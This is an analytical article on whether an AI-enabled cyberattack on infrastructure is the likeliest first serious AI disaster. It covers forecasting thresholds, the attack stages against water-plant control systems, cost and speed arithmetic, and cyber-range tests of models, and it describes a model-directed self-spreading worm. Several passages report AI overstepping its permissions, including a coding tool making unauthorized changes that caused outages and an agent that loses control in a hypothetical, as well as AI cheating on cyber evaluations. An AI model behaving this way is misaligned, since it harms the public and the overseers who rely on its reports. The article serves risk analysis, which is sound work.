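# AI-enabled cyberattack on infrastructure as the likeliest first serious AI disaster

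## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An AI-enabled cyberattack on infrastructure is an attack on the computers that an essential service depends on, in which the attackers use artificial intelligence for some or all of the work. Essential services such as electricity, water, fuel, hospitals, transport and communications are called critical infrastructure. Criminals and states attacked them long before AI could help. Many security officials and AI researchers now expect the first serious disaster caused with AI to be an attack of this kind.

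Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, came close to making this claim in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). He called attacks on energy and water "the most obvious vulnerable vector" and thought they were probably almost happening already, though with AI that was not yet very sophisticated. Axios asked seven former officials and security experts for *The Big One* (2026) what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and several pointed to utilities, particularly water and electricity.

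The claim is that the first serious AI disaster is more likely to be an AI-enabled cyberattack on infrastructure, such as a power grid, than any other kind of event. A serious AI disaster is an event to which AI contributed materially and whose harm passes a stated threshold in deaths, money lost or people cut off from a service. Other kinds could include a plane crash, an engineered disease or a weapon that fires at the wrong target.

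That claim is weaker than it sounds, because with six or seven candidates, a 25% chance could be enough to lead. The ranking also depends on how one groups the candidates. Accidents are much more likely to rank first if all AI accidents, in cars, hospitals and power stations alike, count as one candidate than if they are split by industry.

### First, but not necessarily soon or worst

A little arithmetic separates "first" from "soon". Suppose each kind of disaster arrives independently at a steady yearly rate. The chance that one kind comes first is then its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. If infrastructure attacks run at 2% a year and everything else together at 3%, infrastructure comes first with a probability of 2/5, or 40%, yet the average wait for any disaster is twenty years. Multiply all the rates by ten and the wait drops to two years, while the 40% stays where it was.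 (The numbers are invented.)

Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Axios that an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", perhaps in one year, perhaps in five. He could be wrong about the timing and the claim could still be right, because the claim is about which kind of disaster comes first. For the same reason, a year without a serious infrastructure attack lowers the estimated rate of such attacks but barely changes the ranking if the other disasters did not happen either.

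The first disaster also doesn't have to be the worst. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, equates $100 billion of damage with roughly 100 million people losing power for a week. It concludes that AI that could enable low-skilled groups to carry out such an attack would likely pose more serious risks in other domains. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside war. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage looked qualitatively easier. So if the claim is right, it is probably because of attacks that do far less than $100 billion of damage.

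The claim covers attacks that people direct as well as cases in which AI acts without human orders, although people also read it as a prediction that AI will act on its own. A gang that picks a hospital to attack and has a chatbot write some of its code would qualify. So would an accident that Paul Nakasone, former head of the US National Security Agency, described to Axios, in which a state that has already broken into food or water systems loses control of an AI agent there and causes an outage it didn't intend. (An AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.) In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, he imagined the same thing happening to a non-state group with a less capable model.

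The claim does not cover harm without an attacker. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's incident monitor, describes at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business, one lasting 13 hours, after an AI coding tool made unauthorized changes to live systems. Amazon blamed user error. ICTbusiness' *AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* reports a prediction by the research firm Gartner that misconfigured AI will cause such a shutdown by 2028. If that happens first and does enough harm to count as a serious disaster, the claim is false even though infrastructure failed.

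### How much harm makes a disaster

The OECD's official definitions contain no numbers. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. A single death is enough to make an incident serious. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, so a blackout that engineers repair by evening might not qualify under that clause. Size matters less than one might expect, because a small town can be overwhelmed long before a city is.

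Identifying the first serious AI disaster requires a more precise threshold for "serious". Possible thresholds include a billion dollars of damage, a hundred deaths, and a million people without a service for a day.

The first two thresholds are equal if each death counts as $10 million of damage, since a hundred deaths then come to a billion dollars. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, uses that figure in its question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. The service threshold is lower in money terms. Damage in GovAI's grid scenario works out to about $140 per person per day. At that rate, a day without power for a million people costs around $140 million, and it takes a week to reach a billion. This estimate is crude, since long outages do kinds of damage that short ones don't, but the service threshold would still be lower even if the estimate were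 off by a good deal.

The choice of threshold changes which disasters compete:

- With a billion dollars, infrastructure attacks compete with other cyberattacks. NotPetya, a data-wiping program that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in 2017, cost more than $10 billion worldwide by the US government estimate in *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, with no help from AI. It hit shipping, health care and energy companies along with much else, so people could argue over whether a repeat was an infrastructure attack at all. A data breach can also cross the line with every service still running. CSIS's *Who Pays?* puts the security improvements that a court ordered after the breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting firm, at $1 billion or more.
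- With a hundred deaths, the field looks quite different. Manifold's examples include the crash of an aircraft flown by AI and a military strike its operators did not intend. Either could pass the line in minutes. A blackout mostly kills at one remove, through a failed heater or a late ambulance, and officials may disagree about which deaths to count.
- With a million people cut off for a day, the threshold nearly settles the matter by itself, because few things other than an infrastructure failure could do it. The main competition then comes from faults of the sort Gartner has in mind.

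Shutting down most single targets would not meet even the service threshold. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that about 80% of US community water systems serve about 8% of the population. Small systems have fewer than 3,300 users each, so an attacker would have to stop more than 300 of them at once, or one of the few very large systems. The attacks in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) had a physical effect, changing water pressure in some towns and leading officials to advise boiling water as a precaution, but they fell far below all of these thresholds.

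Forecasters have had to write their lines down in advance. On the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely…*, set out these conditions:

- an infrastructure disaster takes place in a G20 country
- it costs more than $1 billion
- people widely attribute it to an AI cyberattack
- all of this happens before 2025

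The question opened in May 2023 and resolved No in January 2025. Its conditions did not include deaths or the number of people cut off, so an attack that left a million people without water for a day could easily have failed to qualify. The attack also had to be attributed to AI, so one that caused two billion dollars in damage would not have qualified if nobody had noticed the AI's role.

Other questions had much lower thresholds. A Metaculus question, copied in Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, required only one death, $10 million of damage, or a medical facility, government facility or sizeable company being unable to carry on its basic functions. The threshold in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) could be met by a two-hour outage or a loss of more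 than $1 million, but only if a credible body blamed a state or a state-linked group. A crippling attack by an ordinary criminal gang would not have counted. Both questions also resolved No.

### How much of the work AI has to do

AI's role in an attack can range from writing a short piece of code to carrying out almost the whole operation. OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a warning at the low end of this range, in which US agencies said hackers were using AI-written scripts against industrial controllers in energy, water and manufacturing. An attack is AI-assisted when people direct the work and use AI for parts of it, such as writing code or reading stolen files.

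In an AI-orchestrated attack, agents carry out most of the steps, while people choose the targets and approve key decisions. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign of roughly this sort, in which AI did about 80 to 90% of the work, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The term "AI-enabled" includes attacks like this. Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry about a more distant prospect, autonomous military cyber-weapons, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*.

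The forecasting questions differ on where on this range an attack starts to count. If a gang had a chatbot write its deceptive emails and then locked up a water utility's computers, the attack would meet RAND's condition on AI, which lists AI-written phishing and accepts credible reports that call an attack "AI-assisted". It would fail Manifold's, which requires that the attack was impossible without AI and that AI was more than a tool in human hands. Two Metaculus questions are stricter still. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison of such forecasts, notes that they require the AI to malfunction, which rules out any disaster that a person ordered.

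"Contributed materially" means that AI made a real difference to whether the attack worked or how far it went, a test that falls between RAND's and Manifold's. Security researchers call that difference uplift, the increase in what an attacker can achieve with AI compared with the same attacker without it. The strict version would exclude most of what some experts expect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Axios that AI was scaling up existing weaknesses rather than creating entirely new risk. Such attacks would nearly always have been possible without AI, only slower or more expensive. Investigators might also have difficulty showing what AI had added.

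### The computers in a water plant

A water plant has two sets of computers. Information technology (IT) handles data, and the Water Sector Cybersecurity Task Force (2025) gives email and billing as examples. Operational technology (OT) runs the plant. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices that do.

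When the level in a storage tank drops, a sensor signals a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. The PLC then starts a pump. A supervisory system collects readings from across the network and displays them in a control room, where an operator can step in. Similar equipment adds chemicals and adjusts pressure.

Utilities once kept these systems separate from office computers and the internet. Hinchman (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, told Congress that they had become connected, partly because remote control is useful when pumps and pipes are spread over a large area. The same connections can give attackers a way in. Losing only the office systems is usually less serious, since water can still flow while the bills go out late, but the distinction isn't always clear. Ransomware, which locks computers until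 the victim pays, has forced water systems in California, New Jersey and Nevada to run by hand for a time.

CyberScoop's *EPA ‘urgently’ needs to step up cybersecurity assistance for the water sector* reports that a group with links to Iran targeted internet-facing programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in Pennsylvania, in November 2023. Workers stopped pumping at one station and ran the system manually, according to Hinchman.

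### From entry to physical effect

Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, divide an attack on industrial equipment into two stages. The first is close to ordinary espionage. In the second, the attackers build, test and deliver something that fits the particular plant. For a water utility, the whole sequence looks roughly like this:

1. The attackers enter the office network, perhaps with a deceptive email or a stolen login. Up to this point it is the same break-in that any business might suffer, and for spies or thieves it may be all they want.
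2. They cross to the control network. A well-designed plant puts many layers of systems and sensors in the way. GAO warns that some utilities may not separate the networks properly, and where a controller faces the internet, as at Aliquippa, an attacker can skip the office altogether.
3. They work out the process: what each controller governs, how the engineers set it up, and what the safety systems will do. Much of this information sits in files on office computers. For a reliable effect they also have to test their method on similar equipment, which can put a long gap between the break-in and the attack.
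4. They cause an effect. Simply disrupting the controls is much easier than making the process misbehave in a planned way, and serious, predictable physical damage requires the latter.
5. They sustain it, against staff who are trying to undo it. Assante and Lee rate an attack that can be repeated as much harder than simple disruption. Manual operation is often the utility's answer, and a million people lose water for a day only if that answer fails.

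An attacker can also reach the fourth step by mistake. Assante and Lee point out that searching a control network for devices may interrupt its communications or make hardware fail. Nakasone's accident could happen this way, if an agent sent to spy stopped a pump that nobody had told it to touch.

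## The argument from cost, speed and scale

The case for expecting a cyberattack first begins with what an attacker has to obtain. Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs a laboratory, biological samples and the skill to handle them. Someone who wants to destroy a power station by force needs explosives and a way to get them there. BlueDot Impact, an organization that runs courses on AI safety, puts a cyberattacker's needs at laptops, internet access and time. AI can't supply explosives, but it can do some of the skilled work of breaking into computers. The argument has three premises:

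1. An attack needs no laboratory and no special materials.
2. A failed attempt costs little, so the attackers can try again.
3. Once a method works on one target, attackers can copy it to many others.

If all three claims hold, cheaper and faster AI should make serious attacks on infrastructure more frequent before it does so for disasters that depend on physical things. Each claim is partly true.

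### What an attacker has to obtain

An attacker needs very few resources to break in, but rather more for the later stages. To do the testing that Assante and Lee describe, attackers have to buy controllers, set them up as the target does and find someone who understands pumps or turbines, which together amount to something close to a small laboratory. However, governments restrict the sale of industrial controllers far less than they restrict dangerous pathogens, and an attacker who is content with a crude effect can skip the testing.

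BlueDot also lists deniability as an advantage, since it can take months to establish who carried out an attack. Deniability matters most to states, which risk retaliation.

A cyberattack needs no laboratory or physical materials, which is a good reason to expect one before an engineered disease. But an AI accident doesn't need these or an attacker, so this doesn't suggest that a cyberattack will come before an accident. An accident only requires an airline or a hospital to install software that fails badly.

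### What a failed attempt costs

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated for the research group Epoch AI the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. At that pace, work that costs an attacker $1,000 in AI fees today would cost about $80 in a year and $6 in two years.

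The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level has just become possible, at a rate of 75-fold a year, which slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Attackers would presumably want the newest abilities, so the higher figure may apply to them better. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

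None of Epoch AI's five tests involves hacking. BlueDot reports that an AI system compromised half of the business networks in an experiment for less than $1, and that an attack by autonomous ransomware built by a team at New York University cost $0.70. If these figures are even roughly right, AI fees already matter very little for simple attacks, and cutting the price of a one-dollar attempt thirteenfold will hardly change anyone's plans.

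Most of the cost of a serious attack on a utility probably comes from things other than AI. An invented budget of $100,000 might put $10,000 toward AI and the rest toward specialists, servers and test equipment. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI would cut that total by 9%, to about $90,800. The total would fall much further only if AI replaced the specialists. A reader commenting as Mira on Roodman and Bye's article made a similar point about AI work in general, expecting the price of finished work, including retries and human checks, to fall far more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score.

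A failed attack can also expose the attacker. Defenders who notice an attempt may throw the intruders out and close the gap they used. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a signaling paradox, because showing a digital weapon to an opponent helps the opponent to disarm it. Exposure matters less to a ransomware gang that tries hundreds of companies than to a state that has spent two years getting into one grid operator. The claim that attackers lose little by failing is therefore fair for the gang, but the gang is also less likely to know how to damage a power grid.

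A failed attempt can still help a later one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a case in which one AI model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made against the same system. Victims who only partly clean up after an intrusion may make the next one cheaper.

### What speed adds

Working faster lets attackers make more attempts and gives defenders less time to catch each one. BlueDot estimates that preparation for Triton, malware aimed at industrial safety equipment, took two years, and thinks AI is cutting whole operations from years to months.

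The effect could be large. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance of discovering intruders in any given month (again an invented figure). The chance that the intruders stay hidden is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, over 24 months, and 0.9⁶, or about 53%, over six months. A team that needs only six months per operation can also fit four operations into the two years. Its expected number of undetected operations rises from 0.08 to about 2.1, which is about 27 times as many.

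This argument assumes that AI agents are as hard to detect as the people they replace, but an agent that tries many things quickly may be much easier to notice. It also assumes that attacks take time because of the labor involved. States sometimes keep access to a network for years because they have no reason to strike yet, and AI doesn't change that.

### Copying one method to many targets

Copying matters most for whether an attack becomes a disaster. A million people would need at least about 300 small water systems to serve them. If an attack has an independent 10% chance of working on each system, about 30 fail, and more than 50 almost never do. If all 300 run the same software with the same flaw, there may be a 10% chance that they all fail and a 90% chance that none does. Both cases average 30 failures, but only the shared flaw gives the attacker a realistic chance of reaching a million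 people.

Criminals have already tried to use AI in this way. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes attackers developed with AI. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker knows about it.) The flaw was in a popular tool for administering computer systems, and the group planned to exploit it widely. Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented the attack, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the attackers' own mistakes probably interfered with it. AI seems to have helped the group find a method that would scale, but the attempt failed when they tried to use it.

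Attacks on control systems are harder to reuse than attacks on office software, which is much the same everywhere. Two water plants may use the same model of controller for different jobs, with different settings and safety limits, so a method that stops pumps in one town may do nothing in the next. Bahrami and colleagues give this fragility as one reason digital weapons have disappointed the armed forces that invested in them. They also cite Maschmeyer's finding that attackers who gain in speed, intensity or control tend to lose in the other two. By that reasoning, an attack quick enough to hit 300 utilities at once would probably have weak or unpredictable effects at many of them.

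AI could ease that trade-off if an agent could adapt a method to each plant, which would otherwise take specialists a long time. Bahrami and colleagues expect something similar, since they think past operations were limited by how much human teams could do. Shared software also helps defenders, because one fix can protect every customer who installs it.

### How the rates decide which disaster comes first

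The premises bear on how often serious attacks happen. To get from there to the chance that such an attack comes first, one divides its rate by the sum of all the rates, and a short derivation shows why. Write λc for the yearly rate of AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure that do enough harm to count, and λo for the combined yearly rate of every other serious AI disaster. If both rates are constant and the events are independent, the chance that nothing has happened by time t is e^(−(λc + λo)t). A cyberattack comes first at time t if nothing has happened before then and an attack happens at that moment. Adding up over all times gives:

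P(cyber first) = ∫₀^∞ λc · e^(−(λc + λo)t) dt = λc / (λc + λo)

With illustrative rates of 0.10 a year for disasters caused by cyberattacks and 0.05 for all other AI disasters, the chance that a cyberattack comes first is 0.10/0.15, or 67%. The average wait for a disaster of any kind is 1/0.15, or 6.7 years.

Rates that depend on AI won't stay constant, and one may grow faster than the other. In the table, the rates again start at 0.10 and 0.05, but one or both double every year.

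| What doubles every year | Chance that cyber comes first | Average wait for any disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rate | 67% | 6.7 years |
| Both rates | 67% | 2.1 years |
| Only the cyber rate | 88% | 2.3 years |
| Only the rate of other disasters | 27% | 2.7 years |

If only the other disasters become more frequent, they are as frequent as cyberattacks after one year. There is an 84% chance that no serious disaster has happened by then, so the higher initial frequency of cyberattacks adds little to the chance that the first disaster is a cyberattack.

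Cheaper AI helps hackers, but it also lets more companies put AI into cars, clinics and weapons, which probably raises the rate of accidents. Falling prices therefore support the claim that a cyberattack will come first only if they increase the rate of serious cyberattacks faster than the rates of other AI disasters. It seems plausible that cyberattacks will increase faster than biological attacks, which still need a laboratory however cheap AI becomes. It is much less obvious that they will increase faster than accidents.

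Uncertainty about the cyber rate also lowers the answer. Let that rate be either 0.19 or 0.01, with equal odds. The average is still 0.10, but the chance of coming first is 79% in one case and 17% in the other, and the average of those is 48%. Someone who thinks that cyber disasters are twice as frequent as all others on average, but who is very unsure about it, should therefore put the chance below 67%. (Uncertainty about the other disasters pushes it back up.)

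### Many weak attempts may add very little

The rate of cyber disasters is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each causes a disaster, and cheap AI may raise the number far more than the chance. In another illustrative example, skilled groups make 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, which gives 0.1 disasters a year. AI then brings in 9,000 more attempts a year by unskilled people, each with a 1 in a million chance, which adds 0.009 disasters a year. The number of attempts rises tenfold, but the rate of disasters rises by only 9%, and the chance that a cyber disaster comes first rises from 67% to 69%.

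Small changes in ability would do much more:

- If the skilled groups' chances double, they cause another 0.1 disasters a year, about eleven times what the newcomers add. Cyber then comes first with a probability of 80%.
- If the newcomers' chances improve to 1 in 100,000, they add 0.09, and the probability is 79%.
- If nobody's chances improve, it takes 100,000 unskilled attempts to match the thousand skilled ones.

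Cheap attempts therefore matter only if some of them can cause great harm. A surge in AI-written phishing emails and small ransomware cases is very little evidence of whether any can.

RAND's finding that agents enable novices to carry out offensive hacking is more relevant, because it concerns what unskilled people can achieve and not just how often they try. But RAND also warned that tests should include active defenders, and many current tests use systems that never respond to the attack. A novice whose agent breaks into an unguarded network would still have to do much more to stop a water plant.

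Unskilled attackers could also help skilled ones by distracting defenders. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI changes the security of critical infrastructure, treats an organization's capacity to respond as a separate risk factor and includes understaffing among the weak points. Nine thousand clumsy attacks could use up that capacity. If the distraction improved the skilled groups' chances by 9%, it would add as much to the rate as all the newcomers' own successes.

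### Whether the damage lasts

Another objection is that digital damage is usually temporary. A wiped computer may only need to be restored from its backup, without the new equipment that a bombed substation needs. Bahrami and colleagues accept that this has been true so far. Ukraine recovered quickly from the Russian attacks on its communications and energy systems in the first phase of the 2022 invasion, and Caracas lost power only briefly when US forces entered Venezuela. If the effects of attacks stay this brief, many could occur without causing a serious disaster, and hardly any would count under the OECD's clause on irreversible disruption.

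One reply is that a temporary outage can be bad enough. Much of the military record concerns whether cyberattacks can win a war or force a government to give in, a far higher standard than the claim needs. An attack that cuts off a million people for a day may not affect a war but still meets the service threshold. The reply works well for that threshold but less well for a billion dollars of damage, because an outage of that size would have to last about a week to cause that much.

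Some digital attacks also break physical things. BlueDot mentions an overloaded generator whose replacement might take weeks to arrive. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), a contributed article about Siemens Energy's approach, contrasts AI that can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes with utilities that need months to recover. Siemens Energy sells to utilities, so it has some commercial interest in the contrast, but long waits for heavy equipment are a familiar problem in the industry.

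Bahrami and colleagues reply, more ambitiously, that AI could let attackers strike faster than their victims can repair the damage, and they propose comparing the two speeds. In a simple steady-state model, the number of systems out of action equals the number that fail each day multiplied by the days each one takes to repair. To keep 300 small water systems down when repairs take one day, attackers have to stop 300 a day. If repairs take 30 days, ten a day are enough. By keeping up that rate, attackers could leave the country with 300 systems down more or less permanently, even though engineers can repair each one.

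Their case that AI will make this possible is mostly conceptual, and there are reasons to doubt it. A competent repair also closes the attackers' way in, so they have to keep finding new ones. Staff can disconnect a plant and run it by hand, after which the speed of the attackers' software hardly matters. Repair times also depend on spare parts and trained people, which AI attackers don't control. The scenario is more plausible in a war between states than as the work of a criminal gang, which usually wants to be paid and has no reason to keep hundreds of towns without water for a month.

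### Defenders have the same tools

AI also helps defenders find software flaws to fix. The CVE catalog, a public list of known flaws, passed 100,000 new entries for 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026), exceeding the 96,000 forecast in late September for the whole year. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) puts the count at over twice the 2025 total. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

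Because the share of flaws that attackers use has held steady at 1.4%, the number they use has roughly doubled along with the total, from about 700 out of 50,000 to about 1,400 out of 100,000. Google's security researchers count far fewer exploited flaws but also see a rise. They found 141 between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig reported in *Google* (2026), an article for The Record. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 210, two thirds more than in 2025.

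Some of the new entries are serious. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organizations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding such flaws. Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws AI finds. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was helping people research flaws more than exploit them.

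Large software companies can fix newly discovered flaws quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The company credits language models for the volume.

The problem is worse for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and much other software relies on. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let partners use Mythos to search important software for flaws, and it keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. After seven months, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to a VulnCheck count that Poireault covered in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers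 with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes.

That probably makes the repair effort look slower than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's own data and thought part of the criticism rested on a misreading. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also patch their own products quietly, and none of those fixes appear in the ledger. By the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a newer figure of 629 confirmed patches out of 5,087 findings, or 12%. The ledger's 217 patches would be about 4% of that total. It isn't clear why the two figures differ so much, but on either one, most of the reported flaws had no confirmed fix.

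Human review is a bottleneck both before and after a flaw is reported. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which its staff had reviewed about 6,000. Reviewers confirm 94.2% of the candidates they examine, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Maintainers can be harder to convince. According to VulnCheck, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received.

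A published fix protects everyone who installs it, but it can also help attackers, because comparing the old version of the software with the new one shows where the flaw was. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to make that comparison and turn known flaws into working attacks. Greig describes a flaw that an AI agent found on its own in software from the security company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more were using it by the seventh day.

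Operators of industrial equipment are poorly placed to patch flaws before attackers use them. Thapa and colleagues list the obstacles, including old systems, continuous operation and few opportunities to test changes. A plant that installs updates only during a shutdown every six months will leave a newly published flaw open for three months on average, while the attackers in the BeyondTrust case needed four days. Discovering more flaws can therefore make a slow utility less safe even as it makes most other organizations safer. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, which is generous for a browser that can update itself overnight but short for a plant that updates twice a year. Keeping controllers off the internet helps a good deal because it makes their flaws much harder to exploit.

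AI could make disasters more likely overall even if it makes most utilities safer. If it halves the risk at 80% of utilities and quadruples it at the other 20%, the overall rate of disasters rises by a fifth (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2). The rate rises further if attackers notice which utilities are weak and concentrate on them.

Many security experts expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), a Google Cloud executive, thinks developers will build these abilities into the way they write code, making it harder to exploit than ever, but he expects a dangerous period first. Three security leaders who spoke to Otto (2026) for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* were mostly worried about that period, because AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could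 fix them. For infrastructure, it could last much longer than two years, because pumps and controllers stay in service for decades and some makers no longer write fixes for the older ones.

Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared Epoch AI's polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This counts against the idea that cheap AI has already set off a general wave of cybercrime, but it is weak evidence about utilities, because people who answer a poll can't know whether an intruder is in the local water company's network.

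## Tests of AI models on simulated networks and industrial systems

The argument from cost, speed and scale depends on how much of an attack AI can carry out. Researchers measure this by having models attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges. The strongest models now succeed in more than half of their attempts on the best-known range that simulates an office network. There are fewer results for industrial equipment, and several come from companies that sell protection against such attacks.

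### Office networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines on four smaller networks, and an AI agent has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the first break-in. The agent can normally use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

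The April figures below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the May figures from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and the July figures from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.)

| Published | Model | Average steps out of 32 | Runs that finished |
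|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | not given | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to rank the leading models. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, so the newer Mythos Preview may not be twice as reliable as the older one. The average number of steps completed is more informative. If the July average covers the two models that together finished 13 of their 20 runs, they still completed 22 steps on average in the seven runs they failed, by which point an intruder who wants only certain files might already have them.

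Small gains in reliability greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long chain of steps. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent that completes each one 96.3% of the time would finish about 30% of runs (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and one that completes each 98.4% of the time would finish about 60%. If the chain were twice as long, the second agent would finish about 36%. This matters for utilities, where attackers who have taken over the office network must still get into the control network. Real steps aren't equally hard, though. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, reached step 11 on average and tended to stall there.

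AISI also has a set of shorter tasks, such as finding a weakness in a single program. It uses them to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI can't say by how much, because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks and only six of those would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also capped each test at 2.5 million tokens, which is a low limit, so the results understate what the models can do.

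Some scores may overstate what models can do. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached an answer before crediting it with the skill.

Booz Allen, a US contractor that sells cyber defense, runs a separate ranking, the *Cyber Weapon Index*. According to the index, Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control of the test network in every attempt at both scenarios. The models Booz Allen tested did much worse at finding new flaws. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which all of them scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but nine leading models scored zero on a real one in a large production library.

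AI found thousands of flaws in open-source software this year, but finding flaws across many programs is much easier than finding one in a particular program, which someone attacking a particular utility may need to do. However, many utilities run software with old, published flaws, so an attacker would not need to find a new one.

### A worm that plans each attack

In The Last Ones, somebody has to start each attack and pay for the model. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan and Blanchard of the University of Toronto and their colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack could keep going without anyone doing either. They built a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, directed by an open-weight model.

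Older worms carried a fixed set of methods. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, could not spread to machines whose owners had fixed the flaw it used. The Toronto worm works out a method for each machine:

1. It surveys the network and picks a target.
2. The model guesses at a weakness and proposes a plan. A separate call to the model compares the plan with earlier failures, and after several failures the worm moves on to another guess.
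3. If the attack gives it full control of the machine, the worm installs a copy of itself there.
4. If that machine has a powerful enough graphics processor, the worm also installs the language model. Copies on weaker machines send their questions to it.

The attackers therefore pay nothing for computing after the start, and no AI company can close their account.

The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. In one run it reached a seventh generation of copies. It also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended. The model was an ordinary 2025 release that fits on one data-center processor, and the team didn't retrain it. They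 attribute much of the result to the surrounding software, which gave the model the right technical information at the right moment.

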